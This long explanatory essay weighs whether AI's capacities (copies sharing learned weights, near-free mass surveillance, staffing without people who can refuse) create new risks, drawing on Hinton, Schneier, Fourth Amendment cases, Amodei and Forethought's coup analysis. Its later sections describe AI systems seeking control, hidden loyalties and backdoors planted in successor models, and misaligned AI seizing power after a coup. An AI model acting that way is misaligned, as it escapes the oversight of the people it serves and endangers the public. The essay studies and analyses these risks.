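Suppose a company gives medical textbooks to one copy of a model and law books to another. Each copy calculates how its weights should change to predict its texts better. For one weight, now 0.50, the medical copy might calculate an increase of 0.04 and the legal copy a decrease of 0.02. The copies exchange these figures and both apply the average, an increase of 0.01, so the weight becomes 0.51 in each. They do the same for every other weight, and repeat the process with each new batch of text. The copies stay identical, and each learns from books that only the other processed. Hinton explains in *Will Digital Intelligence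 Replace Biological Intelligence?* that thousands of copies can learn from thousands of different datasets in this way.

Averaging might seem to water down what each copy learned. In the simplest method of training, though, if the batches are the same size, the average is exactly the change that one copy would have made after processing all of them together:

(change from batch 1 + change from batch 2 + … + change from batch *N*) ÷ *N* = change from all *N* batches together

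Thousands of copies therefore learn what a single model would have learned from the same material, only much sooner.

People can't copy what they learn directly from one brain to another because no two brains have the same connections. A change that improved one brain's grasp of chemistry would be useless in another, so a teacher has to use sentences and hope that the student's brain adjusts. In a January 2026 lecture summarised by Stellar Moments, Hinton imagined a thousand students who each take a different course at Queen's University. If they were digital and kept sharing their weights, each would know the content of all thousand courses.

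Hinton also puts a number on the difference. If a model has a trillion weights, its copies exchange about a trillion bits each time they average their changes, according to an interview from June 2026 quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. A sentence contains about 100 bits. The ratio is:

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000,000,000

One exchange between copies therefore carries as much information as ten billion sentences, though Hinton's figures vary. In another talk summarised by Stellar Moments, copies share a billion bits, which makes the ratio ten million to one. The abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* uses the phrase "millions of times more efficient".

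All these ratios compare the lengths of messages, and a very long message can contain little new information. The changes to a copy's weights depend on the text it has just processed, so they can't give the other copies more information about the world than the text did. A million tokens of English is about 750,000 words. At one bit per character, that is just under 4 million bits of information, or the equivalent of about 40,000 sentences instead of ten billion.

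Copies of the machine could still share information far faster than people can. Someone speaking at 160 words a minute would need 78 hours to say 750,000 words, and the listener would forget most of them. Over a connection that carries 100 billion bits per second, a copy could send a trillion bits in ten seconds.

This argument changed Hinton's mind. He had always believed that AI would get smarter by becoming more like the brain, according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*. In early 2023 he had the worrying idea that digital intelligence "might just be better", he said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). In February 2026 he told a Canadian Senate committee that "We have no idea whether we can stay in control" of machines more intelligent than people (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). He has nonetheless become more hopeful than he was a year or two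 earlier that developers can design AI systems to care about people, according to CEOInterviews. Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* reports that he also believes today's systems are conscious, but the argument about copies does not depend on that.

### Learning in training and learning at work

The main objection is that the averaging happens during training, among copies that are kept identical. After deployment, a model's weights normally stay fixed, and its instances mostly communicate by text. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton said in 2023, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." This is true of copies in training but not of the instances on the hundred telephone calls. If one customer explains a clever way to fix a common fault, the other 99 instances don't learn it unless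 somebody sends it to them.

The Navier–Stokes run shows the same thing at a larger scale. OpenAI's staff passed ideas from group to group, which they would have had much less need to do if the agents had been pooling what they learned through their weights.

Instances of the machine take in text perhaps a thousand times as fast as a human listener. This is a very large advantage, but an organisation whose members could share information extremely quickly would have the same one.

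People have an advantage in learning on the job. Someone who takes a hundred calls in a month is usually better at the work by the end of it, whereas an instance with fixed weights improves only as far as its notes allow. Workday's account of a talk by Hinton treats fixed weights as something developers need to change for AI to match human capability.

Averaging weights also becomes less reliable when copies specialise. Amodei expects that some groups of copies may get extra training for particular tasks. As the groups' weights diverge, a given weight is less likely to serve the same function in each group.

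The best reply is that companies keep the weights fixed by choice. A company can save records of what its instances did, train the model on the useful records and send the new weights to every instance. Each instance then benefits from work that thousands or millions of others did. This might take weeks instead of seconds, but a call centre can't do it, because a training course can't give a new employee someone else's ten years of experience on the telephone.

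New weights can also reach working agents quickly, as when OpenAI upgraded its mathematical agents mid-run. This example shows only that new weights can be delivered quickly, because the upgraded version may not have learned anything from the agents' own work.

Collecting the lessons may be harder. Customers may refuse to let a company train on their calls, and a model that learns from everything its instances encounter will also learn from mistakes and from people who try to mislead it. Somebody has to select the records, and a person can check only so many. These obstacles make pooled learning slower and less complete after release than in training, but not impossible.

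### From ability to danger

Copies that shared everything and wanted only to help would be an extremely good staff, so the argument holds only if the system, or someone who controls it, also has a harmful aim.

Sotala argues that human preferences are complicated and poorly understood, so perhaps only a very narrow range of goals would lead to results people would welcome. Brown reports that Hinton worries an AI system able to set its own intermediate goals will soon seek control, because control helps with almost any other goal.

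Amodei finds this sort of reasoning too simple, because models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from, and predictions from first principles about how they will behave have often been wrong. But Amodei accepts that some models may develop coherent and persistent destructive behaviour, which is all the argument requires. The argument also holds without a misaligned system if a dictator has an obedient one.

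If all seven premises hold, the argument passes the first test, because such a machine could cause harm in a way that no person or organisation could before. An employer can hire any number of people but can't make each of them know what all the others have learned, or remove their separate interests. This matters most if machines try to take control from people. Human rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, whereas in a group of copies with a single aim, no member would refuse.

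Given its premises, the argument probably also passes the third test, although its supporters rarely put it that way. Copies with the same weights and aims will probably make some of the same mistakes, just as the shared flaw in the hundred instances turned the clerks' scattered losses into a single disaster. Whether the argument passes the fourth test depends on who is defending. More human effort would not be enough against Amodei's country, but a government with its own copies might be able to defend itself. The second test concerns a particular safeguard and the point at which it stops working, and the argument includes neither.

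The result for the first test changes if the premises hold only in part. If copies exchange text, learn from one another only when a company retrains them, and have aims that agree only roughly, they would be a very large and very fast organisation. Amodei's country might then fail the first test and still be the most serious threat the security adviser had ever seen.

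## The case that a difference of degree turns dangerous past a threshold

A private detective needs a day to find out how someone spends a day. Nobody designed this limit as a safeguard, but it keeps most lives private because few people are interesting enough to justify the detective's time. Some writers worry about AI mainly because it could make such attention almost free. Their argument assumes less than the case for a difference in kind. It requires copies of an AI to be very cheap and fairly good at watching and listening, but they don't have to share a mind.

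Practical obscurity is the protection people have when finding or using information about them takes too much effort, even though nothing forbids it. For example, anyone at a bus stop may listen to the conversation next to them, but nobody follows every conversation at every bus stop. The legal scholar Harry Surden describes similar "structural" privacy rights, in which physical and technical barriers make some conduct so difficult that they work like a law against it. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) builds on Surden's point that a new technology can suddenly remove such a right without a vote to repeal it.

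### How a steady fall in cost can cause a sudden rise in targets

A simple model shows how this could happen. An actor, such as a police force, an advertiser or a blackmailer, targets a person whenever

value of watching that person > cost of watching that person

The actor therefore targets everyone whose value to it exceeds the cost of targeting them. The following example uses invented figures for a police force in a city of a million people.

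| Cost of watching one person for a month | People worth more than that to the force | Total cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 20 | $2 million |
| $10,000 | 200 | $2 million |
| $1,000 | 2,000 | $2 million |
| $100 | 10,000 | $1 million |
| $10 | 30,000 | $300,000 |
| $1 | 900,000 | $900,000 |

The cost of watching one person falls tenfold at every step. The first fall adds 180 targets and the last adds 870,000, because watching most residents is worth a few dollars to the force. A resident might some day be a witness, know a suspect or join a protest. The force is no more ruthless in the last row than in the row before it. It could also afford the expansion, since watching 900,000 people costs less than half of what it used to spend on 20.

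The sudden jump depends on assuming that a great many people have a similar, low value. If each tenfold fall in cost brought in ten times as many people, as in the first three rows, the number of targets would grow fast but at a steady rate. The model shows that a threshold can exist, but not where it is or whether the real world has one. It also treats each person's value as fixed, though that value may well rise as the force watches more people, because a record of someone's movements is more useful if the force also has records for everyone that person met.

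### Tiny constables

At a congressional hearing, Representative Gowdy asked how tracking a car with the Global Positioning System (GPS) was any different from following someone on the street. Soltani recalls in *The Cost of Surveillance* that the exchange inspired the *Tiny Constables* paper, which answers the question by comparing what the two methods cost.

They took the case of federal agents who secretly follow a suspect's car. An agent costs about $50 an hour. To avoid losing the suspect or attracting attention, the agents need five cars, each with one agent and about $5 an hour in running costs:

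5 × ($50 + $5) = $275 per hour

With a GPS device, two agents spend an hour attaching it and another hour removing it, which costs $200. The tracking service adds $40 a month. Over 28 days, or 672 hours, that comes to:

$240 ÷ 672 = $0.36 per hour

Following someone by car for four weeks would cost $184,800, or 770 times as much as using the GPS device. Tracking a phone could cost even less. The phone company Sprint charged the police $30 a month per person, or about 4 cents an hour.

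GPS made possible some surveillance that the government could not quickly have hired enough agents to do. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had 3,000 GPS trackers in use in early 2012. Following 3,000 cars with five agents each would have taken 15,000 agents, even without breaks for sleep, and the FBI had 13,785.

Under a rule of thumb that Bankston and Soltani propose for judges, a new surveillance technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs no more than a tenth as much as the old one. They admit the figure is "somewhat arbitrary", but it fits the cases they considered. Police radio beepers in the 1980s cut the cost of a covert pursuit by a little over half, and the Supreme Court allowed police to use them to track cars on public roads. The Court objected to police use of GPS, which cut the cost of four weeks of tracking by a factor of nearly 300.

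The rule measures how far the cost falls, but in the model the final cost seems to matter more. In the invented city, a fall from $100,000 to $10,000 would break the rule and affect 180 more people, while a fall from $5 to $1 would not break it but might affect hundreds of thousands. Courts would also have to choose which costs to compare, because a cost that halves every year falls a thousandfold in ten years but never tenfold in a single year.

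The prices also cover collecting the information but not reviewing it. This matters little for a car's route, which a computer can draw on a map, but for recorded speech, reviewing it was always the expensive part.

### From surveillance to spying

The security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in Slate in December 2023 that AI would enable mass spying, as the internet had enabled mass surveillance, and later restated the argument in a law journal. A detective hired for surveillance reports where someone went, what they bought and whom they talked to, while one hired to spy hides a microphone and reports what they said. Schneier writes in *AI and Spying* that phones and payment cards made surveillance cheap long ago, but mass spying remained impractical because a person still had to listen.

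A rough estimate shows how many people that would take. Suppose that each of the million people in the invented city talks for three hours a day, that somebody records all of it, and that each listener works eight hours:

1,000,000 × 3 ÷ 8 = 375,000 listeners

More than a third of the city would have to work full time listening to the rest, and any listener might refuse or tell a friend. If the three hours include time spent listening to the other person, and most conversations involve two people, half as many listeners would be enough, which is still far more than any city could spare.

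Three million hours of speech at 160 words a minute is about 29 billion words, or 38 billion tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's price for input, processing a day's talk would cost about $306,000, not counting recording, transcription or the notes the model writes. Human listeners paid $20 an hour would cost $60 million. The machine would cost about $9 per resident per month, which puts the city close to the $10 row of the table. Another tenfold fall in price would bring it to the row where the police watch nearly everybody. A cheaper model could make the first pass and leave only the suspicious conversations for the expensive one.

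The estimate assumes that the recordings exist. Schneier notes that voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are always listening but nobody is saving the conversations yet. AI systems also miss important things and get others wrong, though Schneier points out that human listeners do too.

AI can raise the value of watching someone as well as lower the cost. Gmail originally used the content of people's emails to choose advertisements. Schneier thinks Google almost certainly stopped because the keywords it collected were too crude to be worth much. A system that could identify what people were worried about or planning to buy would be worth more to advertisers, so more people would be worth targeting even if the cost stayed the same.

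Once listening costs little enough for a government to store everything, investigators can also start with a question and find the target afterwards. A detective without such records has to choose a target first and can learn only what happens from then on. Schneier gives the example of searching location records for pairs of phones that moved towards each other, switched off, and came back on an hour later moving apart, which may indicate a secret meeting. With recorded speech, an official could ask who had talked about a certain subject in the past month, or whether anyone had told a suspect to commit the crime.

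If most conversations have stayed private because listening to them costs too much, machines that remove that cost would meet the second test for a new kind of risk, because a safeguard would disappear once the price fell far enough. They would meet it even though hidden microphones and inquisitive governments are old.

### From Jones to Chatrie

American judges have argued about this sort of threshold since the police began tracking suspects with radio beepers. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. The police generally need a warrant to carry out a search, and a magistrate may issue one only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. They need no warrant for conduct that doesn't count as a search. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has decided what counts by asking whether the police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as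 reasonable.

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone could have seen the car on the road. But the justices added that "different constitutional principles" might apply if the police became able to watch any citizen around the clock.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a search. Five relied on the physical act of attaching the device, but a different, overlapping group of five thought tracking someone for that long itself invaded privacy. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." He concluded that four weeks was too long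 but did not set a limit.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a string of robberies ordered a phone company to hand over a week of records showing which transmitters Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. Nobody had followed Carpenter, but the company kept such records for all its customers, so anyone the police came to suspect had "effectively been tailed every moment of every day". The Court held that obtaining the records was also a search, and refused to apply the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business such as a bank.

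The latest case started in May 2019, when a man who seemed to be talking on a phone robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to search for every phone within 150 metres at around the time of the robbery. Google could do this because over 500 million people had switched on a feature called Location History, which logged where their phones were every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users. The police narrowed these to nine and received two hours of their movements, then narrowed them to three, including Okello Chatrie, and received their names.

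In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of them. Justice Neil Gorsuch instead reasoned that the location data was Chatrie's own property. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count and that Chatrie had chosen to share it with Google. Kagan replied that two hours can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that using a smartphone means constantly agreeing to share data with somebody. More fundamentally, the police could pick any two hours from a record of everything, which Kagan called "a virtual panopticon".

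Gorsuch questioned this reasoning, reasonably asking why tracking Chatrie by phone for an hour or two invades his privacy when an officer could follow him for just as long without a warrant. Kagan's best answer is that the officer would have had to choose Chatrie in advance, whereas Google had already recorded hundreds of millions of people. On this view, the threshold depends on the whole database, regardless of how much data the police take from it.

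Alito, who had made the practical argument in *Jones*, dissented. He thought the amount does matter, and that two hours around a public place reveals far less than a week of someone's life. He added that users could easily do without Location History. He also wrote that the majority gave no clear reason to protect location data but not bank records, which can show a person's political donations and medical appointments. Finally, he thought the Court should not have decided the question, because the officers had relied on a warrant in good faith and Chatrie would almost certainly lose anyway. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only that last objection. Justice Amy Coney Barrett rejected it but agreed with Alito that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the data.

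Even the law professor Matthew Tokson, who supports the decision, thinks Kagan went too far in dismissing the duration of surveillance. In Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026), he argues that an officer may lawfully photograph a house from the pavement, but that a hidden camera watching it for months may be legally different. If so, there are at least two thresholds, one for how long the police watch someone and one for how many people's pasts they can search.

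The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid and whether prosecutors may still use the evidence. It did not cast doubt on warrantless searches in emergencies. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out that nobody yet knows whether police can write a valid geofence warrant, or what will happen to warrants that require Google to identify who searched for certain words. Commentators disagree about how much the decision changes. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it "important but narrow", while in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Professor Kerr describes it as surprising and expansive.

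### Can the law restore the balance?

The main objection to the threshold argument also comes from Kerr, who proposed in 2011 that judges practise "equilibrium adjustment". They tighten the rules when a technology gives the police a new power and loosen them when it helps criminals, so that the police end up about as powerful as before. If Kerr is right, machines may remove a safeguard, but judges will replace it with another.

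In the model, if each warrant application takes up $1,000 of officials' time, watching someone costs the invented police force $1,001 instead of $1, and the number of targets falls from 900,000 to about 2,000. Surden similarly recommends adding legal barriers where technology has removed practical ones.

Having to apply for warrants did not stop the police from increasing their use of geofences more than tenfold in two years. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The Supreme Court did not rule until 2026. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted that in Chatrie's case the police first asked for further data and account details on all 19 users, and shortened the list only because Google insisted. Google made the data hard to get again in July 2025, a year before the Court ruled, by moving Location History onto users' own phones. It says it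 can no longer answer such warrants.

People who want to restore the balance may also disagree about where it was. Kerr argued in a recent book that geofence data should have no Fourth Amendment protection, because users hand it to Google voluntarily. Tokson says in *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine* (Dorf on Law, 2026) that the justices rejected that argument. In Tokson's account, they have largely stopped adjusting old rules by analogy and prefer to ask directly how much privacy people need.

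Ric Simmons, a law professor at Ohio State University, thinks there is no fixed balance to restore. Kerr compares policing to a zero-sum game, in which any gain for the police reduces everyone else's privacy. In *Ending the Zero-Sum Game*, Simmons compares it to an industry that uses up resources, including money and privacy, to solve crimes, so a better technique can benefit everyone. An officer who can look up number plates from a patrol car finds more stolen cars for less money, and other drivers lose nothing. Technology can also make policing less productive. Simmons thinks the telephone did more damage to police surveillance than any other device, because criminals no longer had to meet in public to plan.

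This is a fair criticism of the tenfold rule, though Bankston and Soltani propose it only for tracking people's locations. A number-plate check surely costs less than a tenth of a search through paper files, and it would be odd to forbid it for that reason. But Simmons's own view also leads to a threshold. One camera in a park is no more intrusive than an officer on patrol. Simmons concedes that if cameras cover every park, pavement and lobby in a city and feed a single control room, it becomes harder and harder to believe that the loss of privacy has stayed the same.

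Equilibrium adjustment may never cover some kinds of surveillance, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, not advertisers or blackmailers, and applies only when something counts as a search. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei points out that it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation that people hold in public. Until recently that hardly mattered, because nobody could have gone through all the recordings. An AI system could transcribe them and use them to infer most citizens' opinions and loyalties. Amodei would support new legislation against such abuses, or even a constitutional amendment.

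Amodei wrote that five months before *Chatrie*. Tokson thinks the decision's reasoning may protect people walking on streets lined with facial recognition cameras, and a court that agreed might well protect what they say there too. But the justices ruled only on phone location data. For now, conversations on the street stay private mostly because few people have put up microphones to record them.

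## The case that these capacities are nothing new, or not what matters

Some sceptics think that states, companies and ordinary software have long had all three capacities. Others think that how dangerous a machine is depends on its aims and judgement, not on how much it can take in or where it can act. Someone who accepts one of these arguments may well reject the other.

### Institutions make up for human limits

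Herbert Simon, a political scientist and one of the founders of AI research, argued that large institutions exist because each person can process so little information. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi build on this idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). A market, for example, lets people respond to events they know nothing about. If drought ruins a harvest abroad, flour gets more expensive and a baker buys less of it without hearing about the drought. The price leaves out almost everything about the harvest, which is why the baker can use it. Similarly, a census summarises a population and an election summarises millions of opinions.

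By this measure, the three capacities are old. A national tax office takes in millions of returns, employs thousands of officials to work on them at once and has offices across the country. Ordinary software can reach further. Google's Location History recorded the movements of over 500 million people, and one faulty update can stop computers around the world on the same day.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, group today's AI models with markets and bureaucracies. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters the model learned from, and with the workers who rated its answers. People have often treated markets and states as if they had minds, and Farrell and colleagues think talk of superintelligent agents repeats the mistake. Science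 fiction writers have made the comparison too. The blogger Boucher cites Charles Stross's idea that corporations are already slow-motion AIs, and quotes Ted Chiang, who suggested in 2017 that Silicon Valley's imagined superintelligence is unchecked capitalism in disguise.

Even on this view, the models can do harm. Cheaper printing helped bring about the French Revolution. Before 2008, central banks reduced the economy to a few numbers and paid little attention to the housing market, where a global crisis was building. Libel law and deposit insurance now limit some of the damage that print and banking can do. Farrell and colleagues point out that such protections exist only because people worked hard for them.

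Their description of the models has held up less well. They wrote in March 2025 that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents, that more data and computing power won't change this, and that the models are least accurate in entirely new situations. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents found a proof that no mathematician had written before. But the comparison with organisations can still hold even if AI systems are agents. Ten thousand agents working in groups, with a few managers passing ideas between them, look a good deal like a research institute.

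### People with machines

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think most comparisons between AI and humans leave out people's tools. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that humans have always gained it through technology. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who act with its help. On this view, it is unfair to compare an AI system that follows a hundred calls with an employee who can follow only one, because an employee who uses the system has notes on all hundred.

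Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people are slow, but think this matters in few jobs. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep overall control. In many other jobs, chance limits how well anyone can do. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people with simple tools at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A clear and lasting lead for AI would refute this prediction.

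Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, objected that evolution had no particular reason to give humans the best possible forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that human ability depends on data, training and tools, so better AI will often improve the human team too. This answers the point about evolution well. But they concede that in chess, a person with a machine can hardly do better than follow its advice. If forecasting went the same way, the human team might still tie with the AI, but only because its members no longer contributed anything.

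Their more important claim is that the main limits on AI's power lie outside the machine. AI helps or harms people only when somebody puts it to use, so a machine that could work in a million offices will work only in those that adopt it. Adoption usually takes much longer than building the technology. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

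Those figures come from the first years of chatbots, and slow adoption may not last. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) also objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly.

They don't expect AI's effects to be mild either. They think that if AI is a normal technology, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian governments are far more important risks than a machine that turns against people, because organisations will use AI to pursue interests they already have. They also accept that one AI agent in control of almost every consumer device might destroy data on a catastrophic scale, but they would blame the concentration of power more than the AI.

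### How closely a corporation resembles a superintelligence

According to Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, corporations are superhuman at mental tasks that divide well among many paid workers, but on tasks that don't, they perform at best like a very able person. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* similarly places corporations closest to Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence.

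These limits seriously weaken corporations as a guide to a machine much cleverer than people. They matter less for the three capacities, which are mostly useful for work that is easy to divide, such as reading a million emails or watching a thousand streets.

The AI researcher Katja Grace has compared AI to corporations to question the standard argument that AI is dangerous. Corporations are more capable than individuals and pursue goals that aren't quite what people want, yet humanity has survived them. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that the American and Chinese governments are much larger and more powerful than any company. If the greatest danger comes from the most powerful AI systems, then the fair comparison is with the most powerful human organisations. Governments have fought world wars and built enough nuclear weapons to destroy most of the world's cities.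 AI could therefore pose an enormous, though familiar, risk even if it closely resembles existing organisations.

### Staff who can refuse

However large an organisation is, it has to act through people, and people can refuse, leak, resign or misunderstand. This is the strongest reply to the claim that the three capacities are nothing new. In the invented city of a million, the police would need 375,000 listeners to follow everybody's conversations. Suppose they want to keep the programme secret, and that each listener has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of telling a journalist in any given year. If the listeners decide independently, the chance that at least one of *N* listeners talks is:

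1 − 0.9999<sup>*N*</sup>

The police now replace more and more of the listeners with AI instances that never talk to journalists:

| Human listeners left | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|
| 375,000 | practically 100% |
| 37,500 | 98% |
| 3,750 | 31% |
| 375 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.05% |

Replacing the first 90% of the listeners with machines barely changes the risk of a leak, but replacing most of the rest nearly eliminates it. Because this safeguard depends on how many people have to cooperate, an organisation can automate for years without visibly weakening it and then lose it quite quickly.

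Real employees don't decide independently. They may all share the same fear of punishment or believe the same propaganda, and secret services divide work so that few people know enough to expose it. Human refusal is therefore less reliable than the table suggests. But the table is right about the direction of the effect, which applies to ordinary wrongs as well as secret ones. A commentary by the technology publisher O'Reilly gives the example of employers who turned down qualified women and minority applicants. Even if these employers rejected every such applicant, somebody had to make each decision, whereas software can reject thousands without giving anyone the chance to feel uneasy.

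Amodei applies this reasoning to dictatorships. Existing ones can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders are willing to be, and those people often have limits. AI would remove those limits. Democracies have safeguards against a government turning its army or intelligence services on its own citizens, but a few people who could use AI in place of soldiers and intelligence officers might get around them. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

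### How a few people could take over a country

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar turn this worry into a detailed argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). It has six steps:

1. Nobody can seize or hold a country alone. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and a working population.
2. Those people can refuse. Mature democracies rarely see coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.
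3. AI systems that surpass human experts, and that control robots as well as computers, could replace all these people.
4. A leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, but could have AI systems built to be loyal to one person.
5. The leader wouldn't have to replace the whole army. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening.
6. One person could therefore take power without persuading anybody. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could eventually replace even the supporters who had helped.

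The fourth step needs the most explanation, because armies would presumably try not to buy weapons that obey only one person. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a head of state who insists, during a tense standoff with a rival country, that robot soldiers must obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority. The flaw might not become apparent until the head of state gives an illegal order.

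Loyalty could also be secret. The chief executive of an AI company who had replaced most of its researchers with obedient AI systems could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model could do the same to its successor, and years later the army might buy a descendant. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until a certain signal appears. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought in 2025 that it would be very hard to do this to a prominent model without colleagues noticing, but that safeguard would be weaker here because AI systems would have replaced most of those colleagues.

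A small group might not need the army to be using AI already. If it alone had access to the most capable systems, it could use them to hack existing military robots or design new weapons, without human engineers who might alert the authorities.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system, if each copy needed no more computing power than a brain. Each could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. But the argument would still hold for a few battalions, which have at most a few thousand soldiers, because what matters is that none of them would refuse orders.

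The argument does not depend on whether developers learn to control AI, either. An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants is ideal for a coup. A misaligned one might help with the coup and then take power for itself. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups* thinks the two dangers are linked, because someone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI with seizing power and can't easily use other people to keep it under control.

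### Machines that refuse

The argument's biggest weakness is that AI systems can refuse orders too. A developer can train a model to obey the law and reject any request to help with a coup. If the training worked, every copy would refuse, including the copies in the president's bodyguard. That could be a better safeguard than people, since soldiers have carried out many orders they should have refused. In the table of listeners, a single instance that reliably reported illegal surveillance would do more than thousands of people who each had a small chance of speaking up.

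Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules of this kind but doubt they would be enough. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may disagree about what the law requires, and an AI system may not have enough information to judge. Officials may not want weapons that can overrule a general. A leader with legitimate authority could demand exceptions and use AI to write convincing legal justifications for them. So they also recommend that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers, and that no single person command enough of them to stage a coup.

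Soldiers vary widely in what they will refuse to do, so a bad order usually meets some resistance. Copies of an AI model with the same weights and instructions are likely to respond to an order in much the same way, so whether they refuse a bad one depends on whether the developer got that response right.

### What is left of the comparison with organisations

The comparison still works well for organisations that use AI but keep most of their staff. A tax office whose officials use AI to check twice as many returns is an old institution made more productive. Judges, auditors and journalists can deal with its mistakes much as they did before. The first test for a new kind of risk is whether it involves a way of causing harm that no person or organisation has had. The three capacities alone do not pass this test, because states and large companies could already take in vast amounts of information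 and act in many places.

The argument that these capacities are nothing new works badly for an organisation with almost no people in it. The people in organisations have protected the public by refusing orders and leaking information, but a machine could have the same reach without being made up of people. The safeguard disappears once few enough people have to cooperate, which is the kind of threshold effect the second test describes. A ruler whose entire staff was unable to refuse would pass the first test too. No country is in that position now, because armies are still made up of human soldiers and human officials still run most of government.

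Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis, but it would be the hardest test of their view. They argue that businesses will keep people in control because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. That argument has little bearing on a president who wants an obedient army.

A better defence is that other people will have AI too. Russell warned that a robot loyal only to its owner would find countless legal ways to benefit that person at everyone else's expense, which would be intolerable on a large scale. People mostly leave such loopholes alone because they understand the principle behind a rule or aren't clever enough to get round it. In *Russell’s Human Compatible*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replies that Russell seems to imagine only one owner with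 an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, he argues, the robots would watch one another for violations, and cheating would be no worse than with clever human servants.

Hanson's answer is convincing for queue-jumping and petty fraud, but much less so for a government that controls the data centres. Amodei thinks that only someone with comparably powerful AI could resist such a government, and that even a balance of power between countries would not help the people inside each one if they had no powerful AI of their own. So the value of the comparison with organisations depends largely on whether many independent groups have access to the best systems, because they can then check one another as companies and governments do today.

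### Cheap thinking and new agents

Other sceptics think the machine's goals, and how sensibly it pursues them, matter far more than whether the three capacities are new. A machine that can watch a million streets could use the same reach to direct ambulances or to hunt dissidents.

Grace separates two parts of this problem in an April 2026 post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet. One is that thinking is becoming an industrial product. Until recently, nearly all useful thinking came from human brains, which are slow to produce and expensive to hire. Grace compares the change to when people went from gathering wild plants to growing them.

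Cheap thinking also changes how thinking is distributed among people. Everyone has one brain, and most people sell much of its work to an employer but keep some for themselves. They use what they keep to follow politics, negotiate and notice when someone is trying to manipulate them. The head of a large company may indirectly control a million times as much thinking as an ordinary person, but the thinking that ordinary people keep is still a large share of the world's total. If that share became tiny, they would find it harder to defend their interests against anyone who could buy the rest.

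The other part is the arrival of what Grace calls "new guys". A guy, in this sense, is anything that has its own goals and acts in the world to advance them. A calculator isn't a guy, though it does useful mental work. Until now, the only way to make new guys that mattered strategically was to have children, so their number could not change very fast, and they always had a lot in common with existing people. Companies are now trying to turn AI into agents because agents are worth more than tools. Companies can create these agents in huge numbers, and nobody knows very well what the agents value.

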